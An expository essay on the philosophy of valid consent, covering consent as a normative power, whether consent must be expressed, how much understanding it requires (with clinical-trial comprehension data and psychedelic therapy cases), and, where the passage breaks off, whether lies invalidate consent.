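# Valid consent: what it requires and whether it matters in itself

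## What does consent do, and what makes it valid?

In moral philosophy, consent is permission to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A dinner guest and a trespasser may do the same things in a house, but the householder invited only the guest. Consent also distinguishes surgery from battery, loans from thefts, and sex from rape. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd gave this effect its usual name, "moral magic", in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996). Her best-known line on it, which Simons quotes in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, is that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake".

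Consent has received the most attention in medicine, though it came late there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* traces the older attitude to a Hippocratic text's instruction that physicians "conceal most things from the patient". The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential", and over the twentieth century ordinary clinical practice also moved toward requiring consent. Philosophers have since argued about what a person's agreement must be like to make an act permissible, and why agreement can do so at all.

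### A duty that one person can lift

*Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) starts with a traveller who is late for a flight and asks to borrow a friend's car. She says yes. Before she agreed, he owed her a duty not to take it. If he had driven off without asking, he would have wronged her in particular, and she could have demanded an apology. Philosophers call this a directed duty, a duty owed to a particular person who is wronged if it is breached. (The duty not to litter an empty mountainside is perhaps owed to nobody in particular.) By saying yes, the friend, who is the consent-giver, releases the traveller, the consent-receiver, from the duty he owed her. Tom Dougherty's encyclopedia entry *Consent* (2021) likewise says that "[p]ermissive consent releases people from duties." Her consent is valid if it succeeds in releasing him.

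An owner who consents to a traveller taking her car releases him only from his duty to her not to take it. Renzo points out that taking the car might still be wrong all things considered, if the trip hardly matters and the owner's family will be stranded for days. The traveller would not have breached that duty to the owner, but he would have behaved badly. Conversely, Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, imagines someone who takes a car without asking in order to drive a sick child to hospital. He does what he ought to do, but he may still have wronged the owner. Consent therefore bears directly only on whether an act wrongs the person who consents, not on whether the act is right overall. Most philosophers also think that some acts stay wrong whatever anyone has consented to, and enslavement is the usual example.

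The ability to lift a duty by saying so is what philosophers call a normative power, an ability to change what people owe one another simply by deciding or declaring that it shall change. Promising, commanding and forgiving are the other familiar ones. Räty (2024), in *The Value of Uptake*, uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's phrase "small-scale sovereign" to describe a person who has this power over the duties others owe them.

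Consent works differently from most ways of changing what someone has reason to do. In *Permissive Consent*, Manson (2016) describes two people walking under an umbrella. One tells the other that the rain has stopped, and the other now has a reason to fold it up. That reason comes from the change in the weather, which the remark only reports. Manson then imagines a surgeon who receives a signed consent form, thanks the patient, and promises to take this information into account when deliberating about whether it is permissible to operate. The reply is absurd because the patient was supposed to have the final say on whether anyone may cut into her, not just give the surgeon a consideration to weigh.

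Promising is the closest comparison to consent, but in Hurd's account a promise creates an obligation for the speaker, while consent creates a right for someone else. A woman who promises to help a friend move house on Saturday owes him that help, but if she tells him he can use her van, she gives him a freedom he didn't have before. Many philosophers think that a promise binds only if the other person accepts it, and fewer think this of consent. A person who consents can also usually withdraw the permission, which is the kind of change of mind a promise is meant to prevent.

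### Wanting, choosing and giving in

Consenting to something is different from wanting it to happen. Renzo imagines a machine that reliably reads people's desires. Suppose it correctly reports that a woman would like a certain man to kiss her. He still has to wait for her consent, because she may decide not to allow what she would like. People can also consent to something without wanting it to happen. They consent to root canals without enthusiasm, and a man may tell a friend to use his car whenever she likes, as a mark of friendship, without caring whether she ever does.

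Choosing is closer to consenting but still differs from it. The philosopher David Owens, whose work Renzo discusses, holds that choice serves to control what happens to a person, while consent serves to control whether it wrongs her. A patient can sign the consent form for a tooth extraction without yet having chosen to have the tooth out. If she never turns up, the dentist had permission but never used it. Renzo thinks Owens separates the two too sharply, since people normally give or refuse permission in order to influence what others do. That seems right about the ordinary purpose of consent, but consenting is still different from choosing.

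Not resisting is also different from consenting, and confusing the two has done real damage. Hurd (2005), in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, describes a 1992 Texas case in which a stranger with a knife broke into a woman's apartment at night. Unable to escape, and afraid of AIDS, she told him she would submit if he put on a condom. A grand jury refused to indict him for rape, and one participant later said that several jurors had taken the bargain for consent. Peter Westen, whose book *The Logic of Consent* Hurd is reviewing, sees a confusion between "factual consent", meaning bare acquiescence, and the kind of consent that ought to count in law. Hurd argues that coerced acquiescence shouldn't be called consent at all, because the woman at knifepoint gives her attacker no right to anything.

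Philosophers disagree about whether invalid consent is still consent. John Kleinig compares it to an invalid vote, which is not a vote. Hurtig, in *Consent and Normativity*, compares it to an invalid argument, which is still an argument but establishes nothing. Hurtig's usage is more convenient because it lets us say that someone consented and then ask whether the consent was valid.

### The five conditions

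Whether it was any good depends, on the standard account, on five things:

- Competence: the giver has the mental abilities needed to make this decision for herself.
- Disclosure: the receiver has provided certain information about what he proposes to do.
- Understanding: the giver has grasped certain information about it.
- Voluntariness: she is free from the kinds of pressure or control that would invalidate her consent.
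- Consenting: she has actually performed the act, or entered the state, that consent consists in.

Writers count these conditions differently. Hurtig lists three conditions for being in a position to consent validly, because he includes disclosure in a single "knowledge condition" and treats the consenting itself as a separate matter. But disclosure and understanding can each be present without the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient who specializes in the disease may need no explanation, while another may hear an excellent explanation and understand very little of it. Writers also disagree about whether valid consent requires both disclosure and understanding or only one, and about how much competence, understanding and freedom from pressure it requires.

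### Does consent have to be expressed?

Much has been written about the last condition, though it looks like a formality. On the mental-state view, consent takes place entirely in the giver's mind, and anything she says or signs only reports it. Defenders of the view disagree about which mental state counts as consent. Hurd says it is the intention that the other person act, while Larry Alexander says it is the decision to waive one's right to object. Alexander's account seems better because, as Manson says, people often permit something as the least bad option without intending that anyone do it.

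On the behavioural view, consent is an outward act, such as a nod, a signature or saying "go ahead". On the hybrid view, consent requires both a private decision and its expression. Many writers call both views "behavioural" because both deny that a private decision is enough. The two views differ on *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, an old Massachusetts case that Hurd discusses. A newly arrived immigrant joined a line of people receiving smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm, not realising that she would be injected. She consented on the behavioural view, but not on the hybrid or mental-state views, because she never agreed to an injection. Hurd concludes that the doctor violated her rights but had a good excuse.

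In Hurtig's main test case, two friends can communicate only by letter. One writes to ask whether he may stay at the other's house in two weeks' time. The host reads the letter on Monday and posts a reply that evening, telling his friend he is more than welcome. The guest reads it on Wednesday. Hurtig says the host consented on Monday and the guest only found out on Wednesday. Kleinig holds that consent changes nothing until the receiver knows of it, so he seems committed to saying that the host consented on Wednesday.

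The verdict is hard to resist, but it supports the mental-state view less than Hurtig wants. By Monday evening the host had made up his mind, but he had also written and posted a letter. A hybrid theorist who requires expression but not receipt can therefore also answer "Monday". Manson, who rejects the mental-state view outright, says that if an owner leaves a note lending someone a motorbike, the permission exists from then on, even if the borrower never sees the note. The letter example does count against a general requirement of receipt. Räty defends a receipt requirement only for permissions that alter a relationship. Suppose a man who has been dating a woman for a few months hands her a key and tells her to come and go as she pleases. She can decline to have that standing in his life, and Räty argues that the permission does not take effect until she accepts it.

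Hurtig's other case is a harder problem for views that require consent to be expressed. A mentally unimpaired patient agrees to an operation, but she is paralysed and cannot speak. Hurtig thinks it is obvious that she can consent. On the behavioural and hybrid views, she has not consented, because she has done nothing outward. That sounds harsh, as though her decision didn't count because she couldn't communicate it.

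The mental-state view also has an uncomfortable consequence. If her silent decision is enough, then a surgeon who operates without knowing of it has not violated her consent. Hurd accepts this kind of result even for a person so disabled that nobody could ever learn what she had decided. Critics apply the view to sex, where the result looks much worse. Defenders reply that someone who touches her without evidence of her willingness is blameworthy, but that this does not mean she has been wronged.

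As a compromise, Victor Tadros has proposed that the person giving consent must at least try to communicate it. According to Renzo, Tadros's reason is that duties constrain how people deliberate, so releasing someone from a duty means trying to change how they deliberate, and nobody can try to do that in secret. On this view, a patient straining to speak would presumably have consented, but one who had given up trying would not have, which is an odd place to draw the line.

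Renzo answers Tadros with a case in which a father sees, through a security camera, that his estranged son is about to take money from the father's car. The father cannot reach him. Not wanting his son to be a thief, or to be the victim of one himself, he decides to let him have the money. If he can consent this way, consent need not aim at anyone's deliberation. Renzo admits that the case will not persuade everyone, and some readers will say that the father has simply forgiven his son. Renzo therefore rests his argument on the purpose of the power to consent. If that power exists to give people control over what others owe them, it gives the most control when it works by decision alone. But he calls consent "defective" when the receiver pays no attention to the giver's decision, and says that the receiver then has something to make up for, perhaps with an apology, or at least an explanation.

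Arguments by analogy have not settled whether consent must be communicated. Dougherty argued that consent should work like promising, and that promises must be communicated. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) agree with him about promises but deny that consent works the same way. Alexander instead compares consent to abandoning property. In his example, a woman leaves her lawnmower in the driveway, intending never to reclaim it, and a passer-by who takes it is not a thief, whatever he believed.

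Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, replies with the example of a scarf left behind at a party. Its owner decides that it is not worth collecting, tells nobody, and then changes her mind. Surely she can still claim it, which she could not do if her first decision had ended her ownership. The reply works well against the lawnmower example. It is weaker against the mental-state view of consent, because abandonment is final, whereas consent can usually be withdrawn. Someone who privately consented and then privately changed her mind would be back where she started. As Renzo objects, choosing promising or abandonment as the model for consent also more or less decides the conclusion in advance.

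Insincerity causes more trouble for the mental-state view. In one of Manson's cases, an employee who wants to please her boss invites the boss to take the employee's vintage motorbike for a ride. The employee believes that the bike does not run, and inwardly she has waived nothing. But it does run, and the boss rides off on it. It is very hard to believe that the boss has wronged her. Renzo answers that people who deliberately mislead others about their permission forfeit the claim they pretended to waive. That may well be correct, but it also implies that what someone does in public can free another person from a duty without an inner waiver.

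Keiser argues that the debate is at a stalemate because each side has identified only one of two duties. The first is a duty not to act against a person's will in certain matters, and her actual willingness lifts it. The second is a duty not to risk acting against her will, and she usually lifts it by saying or showing that she is willing. Between near-strangers, nothing else lowers the risk enough. Between long-standing partners, the risk may already be low, so one can wake the other with a kiss without breaching either duty. Keiser argues that the hybrid view is therefore wrong to require both willingness and its expression in every case.

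Defenders of the mental-state view will say that the gambler is culpable but has not wronged anyone. Keiser replies that someone who points a partly loaded revolver at another person's head and pulls the trigger, not knowing which chamber holds the bullet, has wronged that person even if the gun only clicks.

This view handles the test cases better than any of the single-factor views. The surgeon who operates on the silent patient does not act against her will, but he takes a risk because he does not know what she wants. A guest who set out on Tuesday, before the post came, would have taken the same kind of risk, although his host had already agreed. The drawback is that "consent" no longer refers to one thing, which some philosophers will find unacceptable.

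Whether consent must be expressed matters mostly for the criminal law. Hurd holds that a man who has sex with a woman who welcomes it but gives no sign of doing so should be guilty at most of an attempt. Dougherty considers two inexperienced people who have sex, each willing but too shy to show it. On his view neither has consented, so what they do is impermissible. But he thinks it is far worse to have sex with someone you know is unwilling, so the two camps can agree about the worst cases. The law could reflect this difference with two offences, a more serious one for sex without willingness and a lesser one for sex without any expression of willingness, or it could leave the lesser wrong unpunished.

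Hospitals require both an outward sign of consent and a patient who understands what they are consenting to. The sign can be as slight as not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe. The other four conditions apply whichever view is correct.

### Three answers to the question of weight

None of this explains why a person's consent should change what others owe her. There are three main answers, and a small example shows how they differ. Ruth tells Omar that he may borrow a novel from her shelf, and he takes it home. Everyone agrees that he has not wronged her.

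One answer is that consent has fundamental weight, meaning that it changes what people owe and no deeper value explains why. On this view, the book was Ruth's to lend and she lent it, and anyone who asks for a further reason has misunderstood what it is for something to be hers. Some writers in medical ethics come close to this view when they call the need for a patient's authorization "axiomatic", a word the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes from Tom Beauchamp.

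A second answer is that consent has derivative weight. Ruth's yes does release Omar, and a deeper value explains why it can. In Renzo's own account, that value is autonomy, a person's capacity to shape her life as she wishes. Without the power to consent, Ruth could share her books with friends only by letting them wrong her, and Omar could read them only by wronging her. People are better able to carry out their plans, alone and together, if they can give and withdraw such permissions at will.

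The remaining answer is that consent is a proxy. It has no weight of its own, but serves as evidence of what really matters or as protection for it. On this view, Omar does nothing wrong because Ruth has finished the novel, will not feel robbed, and will go on trusting him. Her yes is good evidence of all that, and a general rule of asking first protects people where the evidence is poor. Hurtig argues that consent itself changes nothing, but he defends the practice of requiring it in roughly these terms. He thinks people are selfish and ill-informed enough that institutions which insist on consent are among the best protections anyone has.

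Now suppose Ruth refuses, on a whim, to lend Omar a book she will never open again. If consent is fundamental, Omar must leave the book alone because she said no. If consent matters because control is valuable, he must still leave it alone, provided that control over one's own things is valuable even when used pettily. If consent is only a proxy, her refusal is poor evidence of any harm, and Omar needs another reason to leave the book alone, such as the quarrel that would follow or the value of living among people who ask first.

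## How much must a person understand about the options?

Many patients sign consent forms without understanding them. Millum and Bromwich (2018) give an example in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*. Miguel has advanced lung cancer, and his oncologist offers him a place in an early trial of an experimental vaccine. She hands him a form that describes the procedures, risks and alternatives, talks him through the main points, and gives him time to ask questions. He happily agrees. A week later, after the first injection, she asks whether the risks worry him. He says he is sure it must be safe because she is a doctor.

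If Miguel's consent is invalid, researchers are wronging many people who thought they had volunteered, but if it is valid, informed consent requires less than its name suggests. Dougherty points out in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) that perhaps no feasible reform would get everyone to understand, in which case requiring understanding would deprive people of valuable treatment and research.

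### What trial participants understand

Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials, because researchers have often tested participants on what they agreed to. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 such studies covering 135 groups of participants.

| What participants had to understand | Share who understood it |
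|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The potential risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% |
| Placebo (some participants get a dummy treatment) | 53.3% |
| Randomisation (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% |

Only 54.9% could name at least one risk. Understanding had not improved over thirty years, and the review offers several possible reasons, including that trials have become more complicated and that researchers have not tried hard enough. *PLOS ONE* later published an updated version of the analysis but retracted it (*Retraction*, 2025), so the older figures are the ones to use.

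Results vary widely around the averages. Across the 14 studies reviewed in *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), the share of participants who understood randomisation ranged from 10% to 96%. In the Argentine study with the lowest figure, about half the participants rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high when tested. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska think patients in ordinary care probably understand no more than trial participants do, since trial staff are likely to explain things more thoroughly. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure it.

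These figures are also less reliable than they look. Most of the tests measure what people remember, sometimes years later, but the validity of their consent depends on what they understood when they gave it. Nguyen and colleagues found that the later the test, the fewer participants could name a risk, which would make the figures too low. But multiple-choice questions could make them too high, because people can guess, and participants did worse on several topics when they had to answer in their own words. The questionnaires themselves are often poor. In *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026) examined 148 studies and found only three tools with good evidence that they measure understanding well, and the most popular questionnaire was not one of them.

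Still, forgetting cannot explain every misunderstanding. In interviews for *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* (2023), a health worker described patients who agreed to join a randomised trial and then asked, "Which treatment are you going to pick for me?" One patient knew that a computer would make a random selection, but thought it would take his symptoms into account.

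Better materials seem to help. *Digital Informed Consent/Assent in Clinical Trials Among Pregnant Women, Minors, and Adults* (2025) reports average scores above 80% with redesigned digital materials in three European countries, although randomisation and placebo remained difficult. People can also understand a trial's design without understanding its risks. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* (2025) reports that, among 80 men invited to join a prostate cancer trial, more than 80% answered correctly about randomisation, but fewer than half did so about the risks.

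### Rival views of what understanding requires

A man may understand that a surgeon is going to remove his prostate without understanding why, what could go wrong, or what else he could do about his illness. Dougherty sorts the rival views using this distinction between understanding an act and understanding its context, which includes its purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. Everyone he discusses thinks a person must have at least a rough idea of the act itself. They disagree about whether she must also understand its context.

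In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), which shaped the modern debate, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argued that valid consent is an autonomous authorisation, and that nobody can autonomously authorise an operation without understanding what it involves and what the other options are. On their view, it doesn't matter where the understanding comes from. A doctor who tells a patient nothing may be failing in her duty, but his consent is still valid if he has learned it all elsewhere.

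On Dougherty's reading, Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill hold a similarly demanding view for a different reason. They treat consent as successful communication, in which one person must disclose the relevant facts and the other must understand them. Their position may be less strict than that, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites them for the argument that giving patients ready access to information about risks is enough to sustain trust and deter abuse, even if no one recites it to them.

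Gopal Sreenivasan argued in the *Lancet* in 2003 that researchers must take reasonable steps to explain a trial, but that participants need only understand what consenting is and, roughly, what will happen to them. Part of his argument concerns trials that independent reviewers have judged to be worth the risk for the participants. If someone may refuse to join such a trial out of ignorance, he says, we should treat an ignorant decision to join the same way.

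Millum and Bromwich have worked out this minimal view in most detail. They say that to give valid consent, a person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. Consent changes a boundary between two people, so both must have the same change in mind. If a doctor asks to "draw your blood" and the patient thinks the doctor is an artist who wants to sketch it, the patient's yes does not permit the doctor to use a needle. But a person can validly consent to sex for the first time without knowing what it will feel like, because he knows how and where he is allowing his partner to touch him.

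In a harder case, a doctor asks Vincent whether she may insert a needle into his arm for a biopsy. He says yes, picturing an ordinary hypodermic needle. The biopsy needle is much bigger, and he would have refused if he had seen it. Millum and Bromwich think whether he consented depends on what the two of them communicated, not on what he pictured. He consented to the bigger needle if he took her to mean whatever medical needle the biopsy required, but not if he took her to mean a hypodermic needle in particular.

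Millum and Bromwich's main argument against requiring more understanding compares two versions of Miguel's case. In the first, the doctor tells him about risks A and B and warns that there may be others. There is also a risk C, which no scientist has thought of. Miguel's consent must be valid, or nobody could validly consent to an experimental drug. In the second version, the doctor knows about C and doesn't tell him. His consent is now invalid, though he understands exactly as much as before, so his understanding cannot explain the difference. Millum and Bromwich say the doctor's conduct explains it, because she takes control of his decision by withholding a fact that she expects would matter to him.

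This shows that ignorance of C alone does not invalidate Miguel's consent, but not that he could be ignorant of A, B and C together and still consent validly. In both versions he knows that the injection is risky and roughly how, while in the original story he thought there was no danger.

Some real trials have problems even on the minimal view. Dougherty says that on such a view widespread misunderstanding need not worry us, but Millum and Bromwich require people to know how to refuse. A quarter of the participants in the pooled studies did not understand that taking part was voluntary. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska report that in one malaria vaccine trial in Mali, only 21% of rural participants understood this, compared with 85% of urban participants. People who think they have to take part don't understand that they are giving permission.

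### What the person asking has to do

Dougherty agrees that a doctor's silence can invalidate consent, but he doesn't think control explains why. A researcher who leaves out information sheets because she believes nobody reads them, for example, has let her participants down without trying to control them.

His own explanation starts with an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian who takes a shortcut through the site gets hurt. Whether the officials are responsible depends on what the pedestrian was thinking, but also on whether they had good reason to dig, limited the danger, and warned people. If he walked in because they failed to warn him, they can't excuse themselves by saying that he chose to.

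Dougherty turns this into what he calls the Facilitative Duty Principle. If X has a duty to help Y make a decision, and X's breach of that duty explains why Y decides as she does, then X cannot appeal to Y's decision to justify interfering with her body, her property or anything else that is hers to control. In his medical example, a physician fails to tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The patient is unwilling to become sterile, but he signs the form. The physician cannot appeal to the signature to justify the operation, because he got it by failing to tell the patient something he had a duty to tell him.

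A physician's failure to disclose a fact invalidates the patient's consent only if that failure explains why the patient consented. If the missing fact made no difference to the patient's decision, the physician was negligent, but the consent is still valid. Millum and Bromwich likewise say that Miguel's consent is valid if he has already heard about risk C from someone else.

The duty also covers only what one can reasonably expect of the person asking. Dougherty imagines a researcher who gives a patient a radium enema in 1900, before anyone knows that radioactivity is dangerous, and another who does the same in 2000 without mentioning the danger. Only the second has breached a duty. It is less clear how much a doctor must say about dangers she does know of. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes three legal standards, which require her to disclose what doctors customarily disclose, what a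 reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know. Dougherty does not choose between them. Disclosing more does not always help, because a form that lists every serious risk may be too long for anyone to follow.

Someone can meet a duty to take reasonable steps even when the other person ends up understanding little. Dougherty thinks that when we tick a box to say we have read terms and conditions we never opened, our ignorance is our own responsibility, provided the terms were of reasonable length. Dougherty thinks the same of participants who ignore a clear information sheet. In a Canadian study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska discuss, 18% of participants admitted that they had not read the whole information letter, and 10% said they had been afraid to ask questions. It is easier to hold participants responsible for their ignorance if they didn't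 read the whole letter than if they were afraid to ask questions.

Dougherty thinks that people who try to understand their options and fail can sometimes take on the risk of going ahead anyway. One might object that nobody can accept a risk she is unaware of. For example, a novice diver who doesn't know that water pressure increases with depth can hardly have accepted the dangers of pressure. Dougherty replies that a person can know that there are dangers, and roughly how likely and how bad they are, without understanding what they are.

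Some duties of disclosure do not exist to help the person giving consent decide, and breaching them does not invalidate that consent. Dougherty imagines a political candidate who illegally conceals that he received a donation from a group his neighbour despises. The neighbour invites him to dinner, but would not have done so had he known about the donation. The candidate has done wrong, but he isn't trespassing, because the disclosure rules exist for the voters' sake and not to help people choose their dinner guests.

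### Consenting to a surprise

Dougherty finds a problem with the claim that the giver of consent must know at least roughly what she is permitting. Nobody seems to have denied this claim, and it looks much safer than claims about what the receiver must say. In his example, Taylor asks for permission to do something to Cameron as a surprise, and Cameron says yes. Cameron seems to give genuine consent, yet has almost no idea what Taylor will do.

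The obvious reply is that Cameron does have some idea of what the surprise might be. If it were a punch, Cameron could fairly object that the agreement didn't cover it. People who agree to a surprise have a range of possible acts in mind and consent to anything in that range.

But suppose Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm, making Cameron's fingers curl, and Cameron did not know this was possible. A defender of the requirement could say that Cameron has not consented, but that the stroking is permissible because Cameron wanted a new experience. Wanting something is normally no substitute for consenting to it, so the defender has to treat novel experiences as a special case in which consent is impossible. Dougherty is tentatively inclined to accept this reply.

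A simpler solution may be that people often set the limits of a permission by what they rule out. Cameron could be consenting to any brief, harmless, non-sexual touch, which would include the tendon trick even if Cameron had never heard of it. The requirement would then survive, but in a very weak form.

### Being in a good enough position to decide

So far, Dougherty's view is close to the minimal one. He goes further because a person may be unable to consent even when the person asking has done everything possible. A small child can't consent to surgery, however patiently the surgeon explains it. Dougherty therefore adds his Absolute Position Principle. If X knows that Y chose as she did because she was not in a good enough position to make that choice, X cannot use her choice to justify interfering with what is hers. How good a position she needs depends on the decision. For example, people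 should be more sober when they get a tattoo than when they ride a roller coaster.

He justifies the principle by appealing to the purpose of consent. We need protection from what others might do to us, but we also need to be able to relax that protection to do worthwhile things together. The requirements for valid consent should therefore be strict enough to protect us, but not so strict that we lose the benefits of doing those things.

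To show that valid consent requires some understanding of context, Dougherty describes a refugee trapped in a shelter that mortar fire has partly destroyed. A medic could pull her out now, with a 50% risk of paralysing her. He could wait for engineers who can free her safely, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse first and kill her. Or he could prop up the structure with a beam, which would crush her foot. The medic and the refugee share no language. Through gestures he conveys only that he could move her, and she gives a thumbs-up.

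The medic has explained all he can, and the refugee knows that he is offering to move her. Dougherty still thinks her thumbs-up is not valid consent, because she knows neither the risk of paralysis nor the other options. The medic should do whatever is best for her, as he would if she were unconscious. But Dougherty thinks a thumbs-down could make it harder to justify moving her, even though she would be just as ignorant, because refusing effectively takes less understanding than consenting.

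Unknown risks are awkward for this part of Dougherty's account. In summary, he says that a person must understand an act's risks and benefits and the alternatives to it. The radium patient of 1900 did not understand the main risk, so her consent seems invalid, which is the kind of result that Millum and Bromwich find absurd. The principle as he states it avoids this result because it applies only when the receiver knows that the giver is badly placed, and the researcher in 1900 did not know. But then validity depends on what the receiver knows. Dougherty rejects this for threats, because he thinks that a third party can invalidate a patient's consent without the doctor knowing. It might be better to say that a good enough position requires only knowledge that somebody had at the time.

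### Why alternatives matter

A person cannot judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing the alternatives. Suppose the medic had conveyed the risk of paralysis but not the possibility of waiting. The refugee might well accept a 50% chance of paralysis if she thought she would otherwise die in the rubble. She would understand the act and its main risk, but she would not realise that she had a 90% chance of getting out unharmed if she waited.

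On the minimal view, her not knowing about the engineers doesn't affect whether her consent is valid, because knowing about them would not help her identify what the medic is asking to do. A doctor who hid the alternatives would be controlling her decision, but this medic is hiding nothing. Millum and Bromwich could still say that he should not move her, because medics have a duty to look after people. Suppose he does move her, she is paralysed, and she later learns about the engineers. She could complain that he took bad care of her. I think she could also fairly say that she never agreed to run that risk when she could have waited, and only Dougherty's account explains that complaint.

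Most everyday permissions don't require knowledge of the alternatives. When Ruth lends Omar a novel, she doesn't need to know that the library has a copy, because she isn't lending it to solve a problem of her own and little is at stake. Knowing the alternatives matters when someone proposes an act as a way of meeting the needs of the person giving permission, as doctors usually do, and when the wrong choice could leave her much worse off.

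The difference affects which real patients we should count as having validly consented. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe an American cancer study in which all 50 participants knew they were taking part in research. But only 20% understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried extra risks, and more than 30% did not know that other treatments were available. All of them may have consented validly on the minimal view, but some probably did not on Dougherty's view. Misunderstanding randomisation may matter for the same reason, because a patient who thinks the computer will choose the best drug for him is wrong about how joining the trial compares with staying out.

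### Experiences nobody can understand beforehand

Sometimes no explanation can give a person enough understanding of an option. In *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that a person can't imagine without having them and that change what she cares about. One of her examples is having a first child. A more playful one is an offer to become a vampire. You can't know beforehand what it would be like, and you would look back on your decision with different opinions of sunbathing or a vegan diet.

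Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, argues that treatment with drugs such as psilocybin and LSD can be transformative in both respects. Patients often report that the boundary between themselves and the world dissolved, and say that words cannot convey the experience. Some also have different priorities afterwards. In one study, long-term smokers who had tried to quit an average of seven times were given psilocybin. Those who succeeded in quitting often said that it was one of the least important effects.

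Jacobs thinks informed consent has two jobs in medicine. It authorises the doctor to act, and it helps patients choose treatments that fit their values. He thinks patients can authorise psychedelic therapy if doctors prepare them well, for example by warning them that they may feel they have lost themselves, or by introducing them to former patients. But the patient still can't judge whether the treatment suits her, because she doesn't know what it will be like or which values she will have afterwards. So her consent can be valid, but Jacobs would not call it "informed". He thinks doctors should be open about the leap of faith the therapy involves, and perhaps use another word for the patient's agreement, such as "commitment" or "choice". He doesn't conclude that they should refuse to provide the therapy.

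Jacobs and Villiger both reject the comparison between consent to a psychedelic session and consent to marriage or parenthood, which people also give without knowing what the experience will be like. Jacobs argues that a spouse is not a professional with a duty of care towards someone vulnerable. Villiger's *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* (2024) argues that a relationship usually changes people gradually and they can leave it, whereas one psychedelic session can change someone suddenly.

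Villiger nevertheless thinks many patients can give informed consent, even by Jacobs's demanding standard. Paul describes a saxophonist, blind from birth, who has built his music and his whole way of life around his blindness. An operation that let him see might destroy what he values most. A severely depressed patient, by contrast, knows what her present life is like and wants to escape it. Villiger borrows from an argument that someone who is almost certain to stay unhappy without gender transition can rationally choose it, even if she can't say how likely it is to make her happy. A depressed patient can likewise consent without imagining the experience, but she needs to know how often and how much the treatment helps or harms patients. Villiger cites a pooled analysis in which 57% of patients responded to psychedelic therapy and 45% went into remission. Among 250 participants in studies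 at Johns Hopkins University, 0.9% had negative symptoms after their sessions.

Those figures come from small, closely supervised trials that excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders, and Villiger limits the argument accordingly. A bigger difficulty is that they mostly measure symptoms. Jacobs cites an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies in which 18% of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5% said they had changed for the worse. For relationships, the figures were 25% and 7%. He also mentions a depression trial in which three participants showed suicidal behaviour. A patient could recover from depression and become someone she would not now want to be, and she can learn little about that possibility from the odds of recovery. Villiger has shown that taking the gamble can be reasonable, but not that the patient understands everything she is risking.

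She may not need to for her consent to be valid. Dougherty's reply about the diver applies here too. She can know that a large change is possible, and roughly how likely it is, without being able to imagine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports similar proposals, on which consent is valid as long as patients realise how little they understand and take that into account.

Villiger admits that the smokers are the hardest case for the paper's view. Few of them were desperate to escape their present lives, and their later indifference to having quit suggests they had badly misjudged what the treatment would mean to them. Villiger concludes that many such patients cannot give informed consent to it and should usually try other treatments first. Trying other treatments first is sensible medical advice, but the smokers' consent may still have been valid. If the researchers had told them that the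 drug might change their outlook on life, they knew they were agreeing to more than help with cigarettes.

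## Does every lie invalidate consent?

Under the traditional legal rule, some lies leave consent valid, even though a doctor can invalidate a patient's consent by keeping quiet about a risk. Courts have often asked first what the lie was about. "Fraud in the factum" is a lie about what the act itself is, as when a man tells a woman that penetrating her is a medical procedure. It invalidates her consent because he does something she never agreed to. "Fraud in the inducement" is a lie about a surrounding fact that gives her a reason to agree, such as his job or income, and under the traditional rule it doesn't invalidate her consent.

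Outside sexual cases, judges more often say that any fraud destroys consent, but they don't apply this consistently. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) compares two New York cases. In 1888 a court upheld a kidnapping charge against a man who had lured a young woman onto a steamship to Panama with the promise of work as a governess, when he meant to put her in a brothel. Two years later another man tricked a labourer into sailing to Mexico for thirty-five American dollars a month, when the job paid one Mexican dollar. The court called this "a shabby trick, but not a crime". Both victims knew they were boarding a ship but believed a lie about the work at the other end.

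It is often hard to say which facts belong to the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people consent to an act "under a certain description", and almost any fact can go into a description. Dougherty's *Deception and Consent* describes the case of Ana Margarita Martinez, who lived in Florida and thought she had married a fellow Cuban dissident. Her husband disappeared, and a few days later he appeared on television in Havana as a Cuban spy. Martinez had known which man she was sleeping with, but not that he was in Florida as a spy. She sued the Cuban government for non-consensual sex.

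American courts would rarely call such a case rape. Sommers cites a count in which only seven states treat every kind of fraud as invalidating consent to sex. McJunkin, in *Deconstructing Rape by Fraud*, finds this hard to reconcile with the prevailing view that rape law exists to protect sexual autonomy.

### Dougherty's argument

Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, leaves the law aside and argues that the distinction has no moral basis. He attacks what he calls the Lenient Thesis, the common view that it is only a minor wrong to get someone into bed by lying about things like hair colour, occupation or romantic intentions. He has two premises:

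1. It is seriously wrong to have sex with someone without her valid consent.
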